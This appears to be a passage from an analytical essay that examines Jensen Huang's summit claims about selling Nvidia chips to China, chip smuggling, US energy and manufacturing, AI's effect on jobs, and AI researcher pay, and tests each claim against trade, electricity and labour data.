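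Days later Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese customers if 25% of the proceeds went to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to review licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, with conditions on security and supply. The government collected its share as a 25% tariff on the chips, which Nvidia had to bring from Taiwan into the United States before sending them on to China.

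Washington approved AI chip sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Beijing then restricted the imports. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending Chinese permission. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, roughly half its H20 sales in the quarter when the licence requirement halted them.

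This counts against the second assumption behind Huang's case, that Beijing would let its companies keep buying American chips. He told Stratechery in March that Beijing's resistance didn't surprise him, because China wanted its own technology to develop. Yet that resistance also lends his theory some support. Chinese companies were short of computing power, but the government still held back chips they wanted, presumably because it too thinks reliance on American technology is hard to undo. America may be unable to create that reliance by offering to sell chips, because the Chinese government can refuse them.

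On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason. The day before, the Commerce Department had issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The rule requires foreign data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk of diversion, now face additional licensing requirements. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators were proposing that Congress review licences for China and that the Commerce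 Department track chips after sale.

### Smuggling and the Senate hearing

The new rule came amid an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned that month after scrutiny of what *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) described as his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He returned 11 days later at Trump's behest. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, and Huang denies giving the executive confidential information.

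On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Exactly a year earlier, at CSIS, he had made fun of the idea. He said that a GPU system for a data centre weighs two tons and costs $3 million, and that he would love to see somebody smuggle one, let alone enough to fill a football field. Nvidia already had reason to take smuggling seriously by then. It had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month before the summit, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments.

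The amount of smuggling is uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, more than the Crusoe site that Lochmiller described at the summit. The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports shipping to China. Most of that gap could be innocent, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first sends them, so an ordinary Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary machines, which is hard to explain unless they contain AI chips. The paper values this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Nanos, Patel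 and Sherman work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, and their estimate of the total also draws on private sources.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He described new tracking technology and a board committee on export controls, and admitted that he had been slow to see Nvidia's place in geopolitics. His first principle was still that the world should build its AI on American technology. His second, which he had not included in his answer at the summit, was that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

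## Energy, factories and jobs as sources of American leadership

Huang's answer on China dealt with who uses American technology, but in several other answers he discussed the electricity, factories and skilled people America needs at home to produce it. He was optimistic about all three and gave President Trump much of the credit.

### President Trump as America's advantage

When a host asked which advantages America has that other countries lack, Huang named only one, and it was Trump. In the wording published in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Trump 'America's unique advantage'*, his reasoning went like this:

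1. A country can't create new industries, bring back manufacturing or sustain AI without energy. Only a country that lives on services and intellectual property can manage with little.
2. For years, people had "vilified" energy production.
3. Trump realised on his first day in office that both AI and energy were important.
4. Under Trump, America can therefore sustain its AI industry.

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. But "vilified" is an odd description of the years before, since American crude oil output set records in 2023 and 2024. The argument also gives a reason to welcome Trump's energy policy, but it doesn't show that the advantage is unique to America, because leaders in other countries, above all China, also want more power stations.

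In the PC Gamer article, Jacob Fox found it unsurprising that Huang would act as the president's "hype man", since Nvidia had just regained permission to sell the H20 in China. Nolan (2025) noted in *Trump says he wanted to break up Nvidia* that the permission followed a White House meeting between Huang and Trump and, according to the New York Times, months of lobbying by Huang.

Trump returned the compliment in his speech later that day. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Speech* (2025), he said he had once wanted to break up Nvidia, when he had never heard of the company or of Huang. An adviser told him that Nvidia had 100% of its market, and that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up even if Huang ran the company "totally incompetently from now on". Trump said he gave up the idea, got to know Huang and saw why. He then asked Huang to stand.

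The 100% figure was wrong, and Lisa Su of Nvidia's rival AMD was in the audience. It is also unclear when the conversation with the adviser took place. But the story illustrates how a president can greatly harm a company like Nvidia through antitrust policy as well as export rules, so Huang had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump. He praised the administration's energy policy again that October at an Nvidia conference in Washington, according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference*.

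### Whether America has the energy

"Without energy, we will not be a world leader in AI," Huang told Fox News on the day of the summit, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO says Trump's AI plan will 'fundamentally change' US' position*. But total electricity supply alone does not determine who leads. China generates more electricity than the United States, the European Union and India combined, according to Evans and Nam's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* (2026), yet it is not the leader in AI.

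The gap in electricity use is also widening. China used 10,573 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, compared with 4,536 in the United States, according to figures from the think tank Ember in Switchgear Magazine. Chinese consumption rose by 503 TWh that year. American generation rose by 116 TWh and should rise by another 114 in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). China's growth slowed to 3.7% in the first ten months of 2026, according to *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), a release from its National Energy Administration (国家能源局). That still amounts to an increase of about 320 TWh over the same months of 2025, nearly three times what America is likely to add in the whole year.

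Huang has since said much the same, telling the Associated Press in June 2026 that the United States was "woefully behind in energy production" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). He still praised Trump's approach. His 2025 statement is compatible with this if he meant that America had a president who would close the gap, but then the advantage was still a hope.

National electricity totals are a poor guide to AI, however. Internet data services in China used about 89 TWh between January and October, only 1% of the country's electricity. China has plenty of power but, if the critics of chip sales are right, too few advanced chips to use it on. American companies can buy the best chips but have trouble getting the power to run them.

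*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that America has enough electricity but struggles to deliver it where it is needed. A large data centre draws a huge amount of power at a single site, day and night. The utility has to study how that will affect the rest of the grid, and may then have to build new lines and substations, which can take years. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that the power going to data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%.

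Huang blames the shortage on policy. America "suffocated energy production for too long", he said in June. But Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune that demand for power had hardly grown for about 25 years, so utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Gramlich's explanation fits the record better. American generation was roughly flat from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s, as Peterson showed in *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (2026), and utilities had little reason to build plants when demand was barely growing.

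The fuels Trump favours also account for little of the recent growth. Boak reports that Trump has promoted oil, coal and gas and scorned wind and solar power. But EIA forecasters expect renewables to supply most of the increase, with 72 gigawatts of new solar capacity and 20 of wind in 2026 and 2027. They expect coal's share to shrink and gas to stay at about 40%.

Trump may have been more accurate when he told the summit that AI companies would build their own power plants instead of relying on an old grid. In *US Grid Constraints*, Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis forecast that on-site power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. They expect 21 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026 alone. Running at full power all year, those would use 184 TWh, more than the expected increase in American generation. The real shortfall is smaller, because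 new sites start up gradually and existing plants can run for longer, but it helps explain why developers are buying gas turbines. The forecasters think that reports of delays are often exaggerated, but Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that she expects 50% to 60% of projects to take longer than the one to two years their developers are counting on.

Local opposition has become another obstacle, and a friendly president can do little about it. On 3 November 2026, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Ohio had 21 of these measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large AI site needs, and others banned all data centres. In Texas, where developers are building some of the largest sites, Governor-elect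 Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

Many of these voters worry about their electricity bills, with some reason. Arshad reports that researchers at Cornell University found data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused on four grids in 2025. Other customers are likely to pay much of the rest.

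### Chips and supercomputers made in America

Huang told the hosts that America had outsourced too much of its industry. He wanted to bring back the most advanced parts, those that sustain the economy and strengthen national security, but not everything, and joked that people always bring up tennis shoes. For Nvidia that meant chips and the supercomputers built from them. He forecast that the company would produce about half a trillion dollars of AI supercomputers in Arizona and Texas over the next four years, which would "drive a few trillion dollars worth of AI industry", according to Speak. He did not explain how he got from one figure to the other.

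Nvidia had announced the half-trillion target in April 2025. TSMC would make the chips in Phoenix, and the Taiwanese manufacturers Foxconn and Wistron would assemble the machines in Houston and Fort Worth. Su told the summit that TSMC's Arizona plant produced as many working AMD chips per wafer as its plants in Taiwan, after early trouble training staff. She expected the American chips to cost 5% to 20% more. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona.

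The chips still need to be packaged with fast memory, and in 2025 that meant sending Nvidia's Arizona wafers to Taiwan. Amkor broke ground on a packaging plant in Arizona that October, but didn't plan to start production until early 2028. Most of the memory also comes from Asia. American suppliers are expanding in other parts of the supply chain. In June 2026 Huang attended the groundbreaking for an expansion of Coherent's factory in Sherman, Texas, to make lasers that carry data between chips. According to Boak, the lasers could cut the power use of AI systems by up to half.

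Nvidia's target of half a trillion dollars over four years is $125 billion a year, or about 16% of what the five largest technology companies were on course to invest in 2026. The target is plausible, but it includes the full value of the finished machines. A supercomputer assembled in Houston counts towards it even if its memory comes from South Korea and its chips were sent to Taiwan for packaging, so Nvidia could reach the target with much of the work still done abroad.

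The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, in November 2026, that most of the money spent on building data centres goes on imports. Because GDP counts only what a country produces itself, he estimated that one of the largest investment booms in American peacetime history had raised GDP by just 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Production had not moved back to the United States by then, though more than half of Huang's four years remained.

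He also predicted that every company that builds machines will have two factories, one for the machines and one for the AI that runs them. His example was Tesla, which makes cars and has a giant data centre to train the AI that drives them. Huang expects everything that moves to be autonomous one day, but his prediction also requires each company to train its own AI. A lawnmower maker could instead buy its AI from a specialist, as it already buys its engines. Nvidia would sell chips either way, but it would have many more customers if Huang is right.

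### Whether more productive workers mean more jobs

Asked whether AI destroys or creates jobs, Huang cited Nvidia, where he said every software engineer and chip designer uses AI and is busier than ever. He said AI does the mundane work, which leaves people time for ideas they could not pursue before. Those ideas become products that customers buy, so Nvidia grows and hires. By this reasoning, higher productivity creates jobs as long as a company has more ideas than time.

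A simple identity shows what the argument needs:

workers = output ÷ output per worker

If AI makes each worker 50% more productive, a company whose sales grow by 69%, as Nvidia's did in the year to April 2025, needs about 13% more people. If its sales grow by only 10%, it needs 27% fewer. So new ideas are not enough to add jobs unless customers also buy much more than before. Even at Nvidia, which sells the scarcest product in a booming industry, jobs have grown far more slowly than sales. Its revenue more than doubled in the year to January 2025, while its staff grew by about a fifth, from 29,600 to 36,000.

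Huang said that AI was creating jobs "in my case", then spoke about its effect on everyone. He called AI the greatest "equalizer" of all time because people who can't write code can now program a computer by asking AI to do it. He said that some jobs will become obsolete, many will appear, and all will change. He called only one outcome certain, that people who don't use AI will lose their jobs to people who do.

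That warning covers who gets a job but not how many jobs there will be. It is also hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as an equalizer. If everybody can program, the skill becomes less scarce, which helps people who could not program before but may hurt those who make a living from it.

Evidence from the American labour market is mixed. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people American employers lay off in an ordinary month. Goldman's economists saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. They also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend.

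Those construction jobs are real, and Chase Lochmiller of Crusoe told the summit that he was bringing in workers from all 50 states. But they come from companies' investment in AI, not from AI making workers more productive, so they don't support Huang's argument. Many will also end when construction finishes, and few people who lose a job in graphic design can step into one as an electrician.

Counting layoffs misses the people whom companies never hire. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*, from November 2026. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to hires that companies never made and named AI as a possible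 cause. AI can hardly be the only cause, because the decline began only months after the release of ChatGPT, before most companies were using AI much, and many had hired too many people during the pandemic. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim to Stanford students in April 2026 that there had never been a better time to graduate, which Lee reported in *Huang and Khanna* (2026).

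Two 2026 studies of programmers test the first half of Huang's argument, that AI lets people produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so there was no obvious loss of quality. But developers under orders to produce more may also split their work into smaller pieces or take on less valuable tasks.

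Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to an article that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. Huang's argument requires more code to lead to more products, and more products to lead to more sales. In their results, most of the gain disappeared before it reached users, perhaps because people still have to decide what to build, check it and find somebody who wants it. Companies may get better at this, but for now the shortage of time that Huang described does not seem to be the main thing holding back most software makers.

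### What 150 researchers can do

The hosts also asked about reports that Meta had offered one AI researcher a billion dollars over four years. Huang said he had created more billionaires on his management team than any other chief executive. He argued that about 150 AI researchers, with enough funding, can create a company like OpenAI. He asked why a company that would pay $20 or $30 billion for a firm with 150 such people wouldn't pay for one of them.

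At those prices, each researcher would be worth between $133 million and $200 million. To justify a billion dollars, one person would have to be worth at least five average members of an already exceptional team. That could be true of someone who knows how to avoid a failed training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it doesn't follow from Huang's numbers. A buyer would also get the firm's models, customers and computing contracts. Lochmiller had offered a simpler explanation from the same stage, calling such pay a "rounding error" next to what the companies spend on infrastructure.

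Huang said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and the original OpenAI all had about 150 people. This is roughly right for DeepSeek, whose V3 paper credited about 140 engineers and researchers, though a study at Stanford's Hoover Institution found more than 200 authors across five of its papers. Moonshot was somewhat larger, with perhaps 200 to 300 employees. OpenAI had about 120 employees in early 2020, shortly before it released GPT-3, but about 375 around the time it launched ChatGPT. A team of 150 can evidently build a leading model, but OpenAI needed many more people to build a business on its later scale. Huang also mentioned only successful teams, not the well-funded ones of similar size that failed.

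If so few people are this important, it also matters where they choose to live. At the October 2025 conference Huang said it was "extremely important" that immigrants like himself keep wanting to study and build careers in America. A month earlier Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers.
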